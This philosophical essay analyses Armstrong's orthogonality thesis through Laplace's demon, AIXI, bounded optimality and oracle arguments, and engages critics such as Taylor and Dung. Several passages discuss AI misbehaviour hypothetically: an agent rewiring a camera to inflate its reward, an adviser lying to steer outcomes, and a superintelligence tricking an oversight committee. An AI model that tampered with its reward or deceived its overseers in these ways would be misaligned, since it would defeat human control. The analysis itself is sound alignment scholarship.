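3. Neither the demon's physics nor the agent's obedience depends on v, so the pair would be just as capable with a different goal.

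The comparison in step 2 makes the pair "ultimate" because it ensures that no other agent with the same body could do better. Any such agent would be following some plan that the demon could have sent as its instruction. The demon has already compared that plan with all the others, so the plan it sent must be at least as good. The demon can compare every plan because their number, though huge, is finite. An agent that picks one of ten actions every minute has 10^1440 possible sequences of actions for a single day, far too many for any computer in our universe to check.

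The agent's body limits what the demon's advice can achieve. If the agent is a thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off, the demon makes it the best possible thermostat.

### One set of predictions, three goals

Suppose the agent owns some land and can use it in three ways. The demon predicts how many paperclips and trees there will be in each case:

| Action | Paperclips | Trees | Matched pairs |
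|---|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the land | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Plant a wood | 5 | 80 | 5 |

If the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, the demon recommends the factory. If the goal is trees, it recommends the wood. A third goal is to have as many matched pairs as possible, each with one paperclip and one tree. The last column counts these pairs, and for this goal the demon recommends dividing the land. The advice changes with the goal, but the predicted numbers of paperclips and trees for each option stay the same, because the demon works them out from physics before anyone tells it the goal.

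If chance plays a part, the demon has to work out the probability of each complete outcome and apply the goal to those outcomes rather than to average numbers. Suppose a fourth action produces either 100 paperclips and no trees or 100 trees and no paperclips, with equal probability. On average it produces 50 of each, which would make 50 matched pairs, but neither outcome contains any pairs.

The demon's predictions can change with the agent's goal if other people know that goal. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss out on useful deals because potential partners can see its goals and don't trust it to keep its side. If the neighbours will sell saplings only to someone who loves trees, an agent that wants paperclips can't plant the same wood. The demon can still work out a correct table for each goal, but an agent with some goals will have worse options. Newcomb's problem raises the same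 difficulty, since the predictor fills the closed box according to what kind of chooser it expects. So the claim that no other agent could do better holds only where an agent's goals and way of choosing affect the outcome solely through its actions.

### The draft and the published paper

Armstrong made the theoretical argument without a demon in a 2012 draft that he posted online for comments. He treated every goal as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and named AIXI as the best possible maximiser of such functions. He also mentioned two substitutes that a computer could run in principle: AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines. He concluded that the thesis was "trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case.

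One reader objected that AIXI can't maximise just any utility function, because its only goal is to receive a high reward signal through its senses. Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction and said he would see what he could rescue. In March 2013 he posted the accepted version, ahead of the journal's December edition. In it he pairs each "measurable goal" with a reward signal, adds the demon and its obedient agent as a second example of an ultimate agent, and drops the word "trivially", writing only that the thesis "seems true".

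The two examples support the same conclusion, but they have different weaknesses.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI acts in rounds. In round t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If it cares about m rounds in all and gives them equal weight, Hutter's formula for its next action is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

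where the brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over, and

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

It is easiest to read from the end:

- Each program p is a hypothesis about the world. It takes in actions and prints percepts.
- |p| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves its weight, so AIXI starts out favouring simple worlds.
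- ξ adds up the weights of all the programs that would print a given series of percepts. Programs that disagree with what AIXI has already seen contribute nothing, which is how it learns.
- The bracket with the r's is the total reward still to come.
- Each Σ adds up over the percepts the world might send, and each max assumes that AIXI will choose its best action in that later round. The arg max returns the best action for the present round.

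Suppose AIXI has a red button and a blue button, and considers only two programs. In the 3-bit program, red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives nothing. In the 5-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the 3-bit program as four times as likely as the 5-bit one and presses red. If red gives no reward, AIXI rules out the 3-bit program and presses blue from then on. The demon would have known from the start which button gives the reward, so it would not have lost any reward finding out.

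AIXI and the demon both stand outside the worlds they predict. *The Problem with AIXI* describes this separation as a Cartesian barrier, through which only percepts and actions can pass, and reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that it makes AIXI a poor ideal to build towards. AIXI can't consider a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. The demon has an advantage because it also predicts its agent's future. If a rock is about to fall on the agent, the demon foresees that the agent will be crushed and tells it to move. AIXI can learn that certain actions come before a loss of reward, but none of its hypotheses represents a rock falling on the machine that runs AIXI.

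### How much depends on AIXI's starting beliefs

The weights 2^(−|p|) are AIXI's *prior*, its beliefs before it has seen anything. They depend on the language in which the programs are written, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice of language hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, because it changes the number of mistakes only by a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

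Leike and Hutter constructed a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. Suppose the policy is to press red forever. In the true world, red gives a reward of 0.1 a round and blue would give 1. The prior assigns a probability of 0.95 to a world in which pressing blue even once means zero reward forever. Rewards can't exceed 1, so the expected reward from pressing blue is at most 0.05 a round, and AIXI presses red. As long as it does, both worlds produce the same percepts, so it never gets evidence against the false one. It would try blue only if red's expected reward fell below 0.05.

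A second construction, the *indifference prior*, makes every policy look equally good to an AIXI with a fixed lifetime, meaning that only rewards within a set number of rounds count. For each program in which pressing red is rewarded, the new language has an equally long one with the buttons swapped, and likewise for every combination of swaps across the rounds. Leike and Hutter admit that this language is unnatural. It has to be designed for one particular lifetime and stops working if that lifetime gets longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior* that prevents AIXItl from acting at all.

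These results also undermine the usual reasons for calling AIXI the best agent. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it would earn across all computable worlds, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter showed that with a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI's *Pareto optimality* doesn't set it apart either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Every policy meets this condition, even pressing red forever, because some computable world rewards exactly that. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". They mention possible fixes, such as making AIXI explore more than is optimal under its prior.

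Armstrong called AIXI theoretically the best agent there is, up to a finite constant. That was a standard description in 2013, but it is no longer safe to rely on, because AIXI's performance depends on its prior. The demon needs no prior if it knows the laws and the present state exactly, because it then has nothing to learn. It also knows what would follow from actions the agent never takes, whereas AIXI eventually learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but generally not those of the alternatives.

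But Armstrong's "decent" understanding of the laws might be incomplete, and he doesn't mention the state of the world. A demon that had to guess part of either would need a prior for the missing part, and a bad prior could mislead it as it can mislead AIXI. To get an ultimate agent, we have to give the demon everything Laplace gave it, plus the velocities, and use its probabilistic reasoning only for chance in the laws themselves.

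### Goals that the argument leaves out

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, might start out intelligent but wouldn't stay so for long. Another agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is a true sentence that a given formal system can't prove, so each gain in intelligence leaves the agent with a new statement it can't prove. Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complex to use. An agent can't act intelligently on any reasonable scale if a description of its goal takes up five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what it wants.

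Excluding complex goals matters less for the pair than for an ordinary agent, because the demon can store the goal outside the universe, where storage space is not limited, and send the agent only the next instruction. Goals that require the pair to become inefficient must still be excluded. The demon can fully achieve such a goal by telling the agent to stop listening, but the two would then no longer form the ultimate agent.

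Armstrong allows goals that nobody can achieve, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. If v counts only success, every plan for such a goal scores zero, so the demon may as well pick one at random.

One reader of Armstrong's draft objected that if a goal is any ranking of the states of the world, there are more goals than sentences, so almost none of them can be written down. This is right if the world has infinitely many possible states. In that case, "any goal" is too strong if the demon and the agent must receive their goal as a finite description, but they could still be given any goal that someone could state.

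### What it takes to measure a goal

Measuring a goal requires a rule v that assigns a number to each complete future. The demon's forecast lists only the positions and velocities of particles, so somebody has to supply a rule for counting trees from that list. Different rules give different counts, and the demon would maximise whichever number the chosen rule returned. The wood in the table contains 80 trees if saplings count, and perhaps none for several years if a tree has to be five metres tall.

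In a footnote, Armstrong connects this to the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols come to refer to things in the world, and sets it aside. That is reasonable because the argument is about what could exist, so it needs only that a correct rule for counting trees exists, even if no one can write it down.

The demon has an easier task here than AIXI. Each of AIXI's programs may describe the world in its own terms, so there is no fixed place to look for trees. The reader who corrected the 2012 draft noted that one can therefore define a goal for AIXI over its percepts, but that defining one over the world behind them would require major changes. The demon has one true description of the world, which a rule can refer to.

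A goal defined over percepts also invites tampering. Suppose a camera counts the trees and sends the number to the agent as a reward, and add a fourth action to the table:

| Action | Trees | Camera's count |
|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the land | 30 | 30 |
| Plant a wood | 80 | 80 |
| Rewire the camera | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that maximises a camera's count of trees will rewire the camera. More knowledge makes this worse, since an ignorant agent might never find the right wire. The demon also recommends rewiring if the goal is the camera's count. If the goal is the number of trees, the demon knows that the rewired camera's count would be wrong, and recommends the wood instead.

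"Measurable" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that an instrument inside the world can register success. Every goal that is measurable in this sense has a neighbouring goal of making the instrument register success, and a pair that maximises the reading pursues that neighbouring goal. The argument then works for camera readings but not for trees. "Measurable" can also mean that a rule applied to the complete future gives a number, in which case the argument works for trees too. Armstrong introduces measurable goals alongside reward signals, which suggests the first meaning, but his demon can use the second.

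*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes reward hijacking as the default failure of agents trained with rewards, and proposes a way to avoid it. The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It is designed to maximize only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward. The paper argues that the system would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient. If that is right, whether an agent tampers with its reward depends on which rewards it is designed to maximize, and extensive knowledge alone isn't enough to make it tamper.

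Some goals, such as never lying, don't look like quantities to maximise. Armstrong's 2012 draft dealt with many duties of this kind by giving a future the value 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. The demon can use this rule if "correctly" is defined in terms of what happens. But if the facts about happiness don't follow from the positions of particles, a demon that knows only physics couldn't tell which futures contain happiness. The argument then wouldn't cover goals such as making people happy, unless we also gave the demon the missing facts.

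### Whether the pair is one agent

The orthogonality thesis is about a single agent that has both a level of intelligence and a goal. Here, the two are split between the demon, which has the intelligence but no goal of its own, and the agent, which has the goal but may have hardly any intelligence. Similarly, a driver in an unfamiliar city can choose a destination and rely on a navigation system for the route.

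By Armstrong's standards, the demon and the obedient agent together count as an agent with a goal, although he doesn't apply those standards to the pair himself. He treats committees and companies as agents when they act like agents, and his informal test for having a goal is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. The pair passes this test because, given the goal of trees, it will produce about as many as the place allows, whether it starts in a desert or a swamp. It doesn't matter for this test that one part predicts and another acts, since most computer programs also have parts that depend on the output of others.

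This answer is good enough for anyone who wants to know what such a system would do to the world. If the land ends up covered with factories, it doesn't matter for that purpose whether one mind or two parts of a machine caused it.

The example is less satisfying as a reply to someone who thinks that understanding changes what an agent wants. On that view, a being that really understood what a forest was, and what it would mean to lose one, would stop caring so much about paperclips. The example can't test this, because the demon only gives the agent instructions, and by design nothing the demon knows can change the agent's goal. Armstrong has shown that prediction and goals can be kept apart, but not that they would stay apart in a single mind whose knowledge could affect its goals.

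### Whether the demon would know what is right

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anybody thinks. If it is correct, a demon that knew everything would know these truths, and perhaps nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being motivated to act on it. The demon might then refuse to advise an agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

Armstrong sets moral realism aside for two reasons. First, he wants to answer a mainly empirical question about which motivations one could program into an AI, but philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. Second, he hopes that looking at machines will help with the philosophical question. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

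Even if moral realists feel that this avoids the issue, they have to say which of the argument's three steps fails. Calculating where particles will go takes physics, counting the paperclips in the result takes arithmetic, and the agent that carries out the advice could be a remote-controlled digger. The weak point, if there is one, is that the demon might decide to lie. A demon that wanted to save the trees would only have to report fewer than five paperclips for each of the factory and the divided land, and an obedient agent with the paperclip goal would plant the wood.

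So the objection works only if the demon is moved by what it knows. The definition of Laplace's demon includes knowledge of moral truths only if they follow from the physical facts, and it doesn't include motives. The demon could predict every word moral philosophers will ever write in the same way it predicts the weather, without agreeing with any of them.

Bostrom argued earlier that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or might be built so differently from a human that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. The demon is an example of the last possibility, since it carries out a computation and need not want anything.

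Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They distinguish *instrumental intelligence*, which finds good ways to reach a given goal, from *general intelligence*, which can also ask whether the goal is worth having. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think warnings that a superintelligent AI would escape human control assume general intelligence, and a generally intelligent agent could reconsider its goals, as people do.

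Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, far better than any real one. In the usual story, the program can work out that it won't win if someone switches it off and that it might win by bribing its opponent, but it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why its thinking should stop there. If it can reason about things outside the game to find better ways of winning, it should also be able to question the point of winning.

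The demon is a useful test for this because nothing could look further beyond the board. It can work out what would happen if the agent changed its goal. Suppose we add "adopt the goal of trees" to the list of actions. If the agent took that action, it would plant the wood, and the result would be 5 paperclips and 80 trees. Judged by the agent's present goal, that result is worth 5 and the factory is worth 100, so the demon recommends the factory. It rejects the change of goal even though it has considered it with complete knowledge.

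Dung makes the same reply in general terms in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence being excellent at moral reasoning. It might even write the best ethics papers in the world. But if all it wants is paperclips, it normally has no motive to change its goals to match its moral conclusions.

Dung considers the obvious answer that people do change their final goals after thinking about them. One of his replies is that a human being's final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. I'd have trouble fitting a hunger striker into that picture, 

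and it turns most of what people care about, including morality, into a mere means to staying alive. His other reply is better. Humans and AI systems are very different creatures, and intelligence may be independent of final goals in one and not in the other.

The hardest case for Dung is an argument he takes from Olle Häggström. It combines moral realism with the claims that moral truths are knowable and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it, a view called *moral internalism*. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% internalism. Between 7% and 41% could therefore hold both, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

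He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral knowledge causes. Internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. They say that such a professor isn't really making moral judgements, only using the words. Similarly, if the demon printed "it is wrong to cut down this forest" and then explained how to do it, internalists would conclude that the demon hadn't sincerely judged it wrong, but the forest would still be cut down.

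This reply works for the pair. To defeat it, a realist would have to hold that nothing could calculate the physical results of an action without also coming to care about them. That is hard to believe, since pocket calculators can calculate without caring about anything. Two other suggestions concern how an agent becomes intelligent. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, thinks that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. A reader of Armstrong's draft suggested that an agent may need philosophical ability to improve itself past a certain level, and that this ability might lead all such agents to the same goal. Armstrong answered that he wanted to show this was very unlikely, not impossible, and asked why the same wouldn't be true of mathematical ability. Neither suggestion affects the demon, which never learns or improves, but both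 could matter for an agent that somebody has to build or train.

### The existence claim that survives

After these objections, the claim that the demon supports is as follows:

Suppose a finite rule can express a goal by giving each complete future a number, and the goal doesn't refer to the intelligence of the adviser and agent as a pair. For any such goal, there is a possible adviser and agent pair that chooses among the agent's plans at least as well, by that goal, as anything else could.

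The demon can give an obedient agent the best plan for any goal if three conditions hold. The laws of nature must fix either one future or a probability for each possible future, which rules out worlds with masses on Norton's dome. A best plan must exist, as it always does when the number of plans is finite. And other people must respond to what the agent does, not to its goal.

"Possible" here means only that the description contains no contradiction. Bostrom similarly cautions that his own thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong goes further in his abstract, claiming that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals "can exist in our universe", and he includes theoretical agents such as AIXI. The demon and the agent it advises don't support that claim, because one of them is outside our universe.

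## From an impossible agent to one that could be built

Armstrong concedes that AIXI and Laplace's demon are impossible in practice and that their computable substitutes need incredible amounts of computing power. He therefore turns from his ultimate agents to *realisable* ones, which could exist in our world with finite data, time and computing power. He gives two arguments that highly intelligent agents of this kind can have almost any goal. One uses an impossible agent as a designer, and the other replaces the demon with a machine that people might be able to build.

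### Existing, being buildable and being likely

People easily run together three claims about a goal G:

1. A highly intelligent realisable agent with goal G can exist.
2. People could build one, if they could build a highly intelligent agent at all.
3. The training methods that people actually use are likely to produce one.

One of the possible 300-page novels is probably better than any ever written. That doesn't mean a living novelist could write it, much less that it will win next year's prizes.

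Armstrong distinguishes the first two claims. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents we could build but don't prove it. For those agents he claims only a weaker thesis, that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little.

His 2012 draft came closer to the third claim. In it, Armstrong proposed a "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis", which says that we should treat almost any goal as possible while we don't know how people will build superintelligent AI. He expected the range of possible goals to narrow as research advanced, until the thesis had "pretty much collapsed" just before the first AIs were built. One reader objected that a Bayesian would talk about probabilities rather than possibilities, and that it would be clearly wrong to treat every goal as equally probable. Armstrong promised to restructure the passage, but the published paper leaves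 it out.

### The impossible designer

Suppose a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources has goal G. Its task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G there. The super-agent is intelligent enough to find the design that achieves G most effectively within our world's limits. Armstrong concludes that if the super-agent can succeed in the thought experiment, the AI it designs can exist, even though the super-agent can't.

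He is right that the designer's impossibility doesn't matter. A being that could read every possible 300-page novel could pick out the best one, and any printer could print it. But if novels could be only three words long, even the best one wouldn't be worth much. Similarly, the best realisable agent for G might not be very intelligent.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this idea of "best within limits" precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program on the same machine would do better. For a machine M, a kind of environment E and a goal G, it is

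p* = arg max V(p, M, E, G), over all programs p that M can run

where V is how well, on average, the machine achieves G when it runs p. Time counts as part of the problem. A program that finds the perfect chess move after a century is useless in a tournament, because it loses on the clock. The bounded-optimal program plays the best chess that its machine can manage in the time allowed. Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, for programs that would match the best one if they had a machine some fixed number of times faster, however complex the environment became.

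A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must score highest on any goal that assigns scores to outcomes. Every such machine therefore has a bounded-optimal program for every such goal. Even a pocket calculator has one for chess, though that program may barely be able to play.

The argument works only if V(p*, M, E, G) is high for some machine that could exist. Armstrong's condition "if the super-agent can succeed" includes this requirement, but the super-agent succeeds exactly when a highly intelligent realisable agent with goal G is possible. The thought experiment therefore can't be evidence that such an agent is possible, because it only restates the question in a way that makes a negative answer sound odd.

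Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goal G, a highly motivated human society would fail to design an efficient agent with that goal, even with huge resources and a million years. They must also say that no pattern of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. To motivate the society, he imagines a truthful and powerful being who will reward it for a working design and destroy it if it fails. The being also promises that nobody will ever run the program.

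A reader of the draft pointed out that these claims are extraordinary only when made about a goal chosen in advance. An opponent needs to find just one goal, out of an enormous number, for which they are true. This is a good objection to "any goal whatever", but Armstrong defends "more or less any" goal, so a few exceptions would not refute him. An opponent would need to find whole categories of goals that no intelligent agent could have.

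Humans provide better evidence than the super-agent. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would find it no harder than usual to reason about how to make more paperclips, or to remember to eat while making them. So an intelligent mind can work effectively towards making paperclips. Armstrong suggests combining employer and employee in one program. A simple part measures progress towards G and gives rewards, and a human-level part does whatever earns them. If human-level AI is possible, this is a good reason to think that human-level agents can have almost any goal towards which a program can measure progress. Extending this claim to agents far above human level requires the further assumption that such intelligence is possible.

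The argument from an impossible designer supports only the claim that an agent with goal G can exist. A machine with one megabyte of memory can hold any one of 2^8,000,000 different programs, a number with about 2.4 million digits. The super-agent could test them all, but human builders would need some other way to find a good one.

### An oracle in the demon's place

Armstrong's other argument starts with parts that people might build. He supposes that they have an oracle, by which he means a superintelligence that gives accurate answers, including about the likely results of decisions. They attach it to a human-level AI with goal G. This AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each of various actions, and takes the one that serves G best. The combined system is a superintelligent AI with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that people could build such an oracle.

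Armstrong adds that every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. If only agents with certain goals could be superintelligent, an agent would lose that ability when its goal changed. It would be strange if someone who could predict next year's harvest could no longer do so after they stopped caring about food.

This argument goes further than the one about the impossible designer because it concerns what people could build. But it holds only if the oracle exists, is accurate (the next section covers what happens when it isn't), and answers honestly whatever G is.

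Someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis doesn't have to accept all of this. Suppose that every superintelligence comes to care about forests. One might answer honestly about harvests and bridges, but lie or refuse to answer when a paperclip agent asks about a factory. Armstrong could reply that such a system isn't an oracle, since an oracle by definition answers accurately. The doubter can then accept that oracles are impossible, because people could still build superhuman predictors that help only some of the agents who consult them.

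Armstrong offers several ways to get around an unwilling superintelligence. One is to have a large committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to G, check everything it does. He accepts that this would work only for a moderate superintelligence, not for one that could trick any group of human-level minds.

Another method is to promise an AI that loves humans a large enough reward if it works towards G for a day, switch it off that evening, and start a fresh copy the next morning. Armstrong argues that the program's behaviour during the day depends on its inputs, not on what happens to it afterwards. That is true, but the AI will work for the reward only if it expects to receive it, so the method requires people to be able to deceive a superintelligence every morning.

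He also suggests building an AI that cares only about a game or some other fictional world that people control. People could then trade changes in the game for advice about the real world. This is more promising because the AI has no interest in forests and so no reason to lie about them. But it requires that a superintelligence can go on caring only about a game, which his opponents deny.

The agent must also think to ask about the best plans, a condition Armstrong doesn't discuss. The demon compares every plan open to its agent, but the oracle tells a human-level agent only about the plans the agent asks about. This hardly matters in chess, where a player with thirty legal moves could ask which of them still allow a forced win, and then play perfectly. But a chemist looking for a new medicine has far too many possible molecules to ask about. A human-level agent would ask about the ones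 it could think of, so it would choose very well from a list of ordinary candidates.

The agent could instead ask, "Which molecule should I make?", but an oracle that could answer such questions for every goal G would already be a superintelligent planner, and whether people can build one is what's in dispute. The argument is most convincing when the oracle only has to predict and the agent has a short list of options, or can search a long list efficiently with the oracle's help.

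Under these conditions, the oracle supports the claim that people could build a superintelligent agent with goal G, but no claim about which goals training is likely to produce.

### A hundred choices

Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices. There are 2^100 such plans, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. The demon can check them all, but an agent that could be built needs shortcuts that find a good plan without checking most of the others. Whether it has such shortcuts depends on the goal.

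An agent is given a panel of 100 switches. In one version, each switch controls its own lamp, and the goal is to light as many lamps as possible. The agent can flip the switches one at a time and keep each change that lights a lamp, so every lamp is on once it has tried all 100 switches. In the other version, the panel is a lock that opens for only one setting of the switches and gives no hint when a setting is close. If the agent can't look inside, it can only keep trying settings, and it will need more than 6 × 10²⁹ attempts on average.

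Armstrong's exclusion of hopelessly complex goals doesn't rule out either goal, because each can be stated in one sentence. An agent can want to open the lock, but it won't be good at opening it.

Yudkowsky allows for such differences by distinguishing two forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form says that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal that can be pursued effectively. The strong form says that wanting G adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve G. The lock is not a counterexample to the strong form, because opening it would be just as hard for an agent that only wanted to be paid for doing so.

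He tests the strong thesis by imagining that aliens pay an agent to pursue G. If the thesis is true, an agent that wants G for its own sake should be able to do at least as well as the paid agent could. The thesis would be false if, for example, an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by being too stupid to notice that they were pointless. An agent paid to make paperclips wouldn't need this defect, so it could be more intelligent.

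Bounded optimality makes the test easier to pass than it looks, because V measures only results. Suppose a program wants people to be happy but firmly believes that paperclips will earn people a great reward in another universe, which the program can never observe. It will make as many paperclips as it can. This program is one of the candidates for p*, so the best program for paperclips must do at least as well. It also passes Armstrong's informal test for having the goal of making paperclips.

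In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) suggests moving the aliens' payment to the far future or another universe in this way, so that the belief works more like a final goal. She worries that the agent may change its mind about what the aliens want as it gets more intelligent.

### The price of switching goals

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post by the researcher Beren, describes a different kind of problem. In some AI systems, one part models the world, another searches for plans, and a third scores the results according to the goal. Engineers can replace the scoring part without changing the others. The demon works this way, but such a system needs a lot of computation because it has to search for a plan at every step.

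Many learning systems save this effort by learning directly which action to take. For example, if a delivery robot in a town with 1,000 junctions only ever goes to the depot, it can store one arrow for each junction, showing which way to turn. It then needs no planning, but the arrows won't help it find the hospital. To reach any destination, it would need about a million arrows, or a map and enough computing power to plan each trip.

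A system that learns only from rewards may also never learn facts that don't affect those rewards. The depot robot needn't know that a hospital exists, and changing its goal later won't give it that knowledge. The post concludes that we shouldn't expect AI systems to be fully flexible by default. How flexible they become will depend on how much performance they lose by being flexible.

This is a good argument about switching goals, but it doesn't show that some goals are harder to have than others. A robot built for the hospital needs 1,000 arrows, just like a robot built for the depot. The post distinguishes being able to design an agent for any goal from being able to change an agent's goal while it is running, and discusses only the second. A reader replied that design was the core of the thesis. Beren called this a fair point, moved the distinction from a footnote into the main text,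 and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for the property.

The strong thesis therefore still holds, but the oracle argument is weaker in practice. An oracle that can advise agents with any goal has to keep the whole map, including everything the present goal doesn't need. The impossible designer avoids this because it can design a separate specialist for each G. If specialists require far fewer resources, developers may have little reason to build the general oracle that Armstrong's other argument relies on.

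### Shortcuts that may favour some goals

To refute the strong thesis, one would have to show that the shortcuts themselves work better for some goals than for others, even when the goals are equally easy to achieve. According to Yudkowsky, who warns that he may not be quoting correctly, the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes this possibility seriously. Christiano gives a significant probability to the idea that powerful realisable agents can keep only certain goals stable when they examine and retrain themselves, though he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome.

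His example is a goal defined directly over what an agent senses. Suppose an agent retrains part of itself to make more trees. At every step it can check whether its camera's tree count has gone up, but it can't check the actual number of trees as directly. Retraining might then preserve the goal of a high camera count and gradually lose the goal of real trees. Yudkowsky points out that this would be bad because most goals people care about aren't about camera readings.

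Yudkowsky is less worried by the idea that only agents with kind goals can be efficient. Researchers have written down exact designs for agents that reason about their own future versions. These designs work with any goal, but they are wildly impractical. He writes that, as of early 2017, the latest designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n) steps, statements of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and statements of size 7 about 3 × 10³⁸. Anyone denying orthogonality here would have to claim that researchers could make such a design practical for protecting all sapient life but not for making paperclips.

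Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the designs suggests this. But Christiano's doubt is about what happens when engineers replace exact reasoning with practical training, a step the exact designs leave out. The designs are good evidence that an ideal agent can have any goal, but much weaker evidence about which goals remain possible with practical training.

Taylor makes a broader version of this complaint. She thinks defenders of orthogonality assume what they need to prove when they start from agents with perfect probabilities and consistent preferences. No agent that could be built can calculate those in a complex world, so starting from such agents already assumes an extremely high level of intelligence. She expects less intelligent agents to have inconsistent beliefs and preferences, and to change both as they become more intelligent.

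She calls her own view the *obliqueness thesis*. It holds that greater intelligence changes an agent's goals without leading every agent to the same ones, and that an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. It therefore rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and *diagonality*, the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows.

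One of Taylor's arguments is that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. For example, an agent who thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely might value taking an umbrella at 4 in rain and 1 in sunshine, and leaving it at home at 0 in rain and 3 in sunshine. Taking it has an expected value of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for leaving it. If the odds of rain double, so that its probability is two thirds, and the value of everything that happens in rain halves, the expected values become 5/3 and 1. Both have shrunk by a third, so the agent makes the same choice. Beliefs change as an agent learns, so if we can redescribe values as beliefs in this way, Taylor doubts that values will stay fixed.

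This shows that nobody can always infer an agent's values from its behaviour. A designer could still write the values down separately and let the agent revise only its beliefs.

Her argument about concepts is harder to answer. People usually state goals in terms of a picture of what the world contains, and a more intelligent agent tends to replace its early picture with a better one. An agent told to make paperclips may start by thinking in terms of everyday objects and later think in terms of quantum fields. It will then have to decide which patterns in the fields count as paperclips. Its old goal may not settle this, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating it. The demon doesn't face this problem because it knows the true physics from the start, but an agent that has to discover physics may come to pursue something rather different from what its builders wrote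 down.

However, this difficulty mainly affects agents that learn. The impossible designer could state the goal in terms of the final physics before the agent first acted. A reader of Taylor's essay similarly argued that the weak thesis survives, because an agent of any intelligence could in principle arrive at any coherent goal stated in terms that closely match reality. Taylor herself rejects diagonality because something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. So she disagrees with Armstrong more about which agents are natural and likely than about which can exist.

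Estimates of how far goals would change are guesses. Taylor puts the angle between intelligence and values at about 3 degrees, almost diagonal, though she isn't sure what question she is answering. The same reader thought the angle was more like 60 degrees.

### Which goals developers would produce

Several readers had already raised the question of likelihood in 2012, when discussing Armstrong's draft. One cited AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "Interdependency Thesis". As the reader described it, almost any goal can in principle be combined with almost any degree of intelligence, but in practice the two will be strongly correlated in some complex way.

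Goertzel allows that strange agents could exist. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he describes intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and says the goal could even be to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He finds it useful to separate goals from methods in his own work, although he thinks this way of modelling intelligence has limits. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubt that any method could guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly to humans, but they look for ways to make friendliness more likely.

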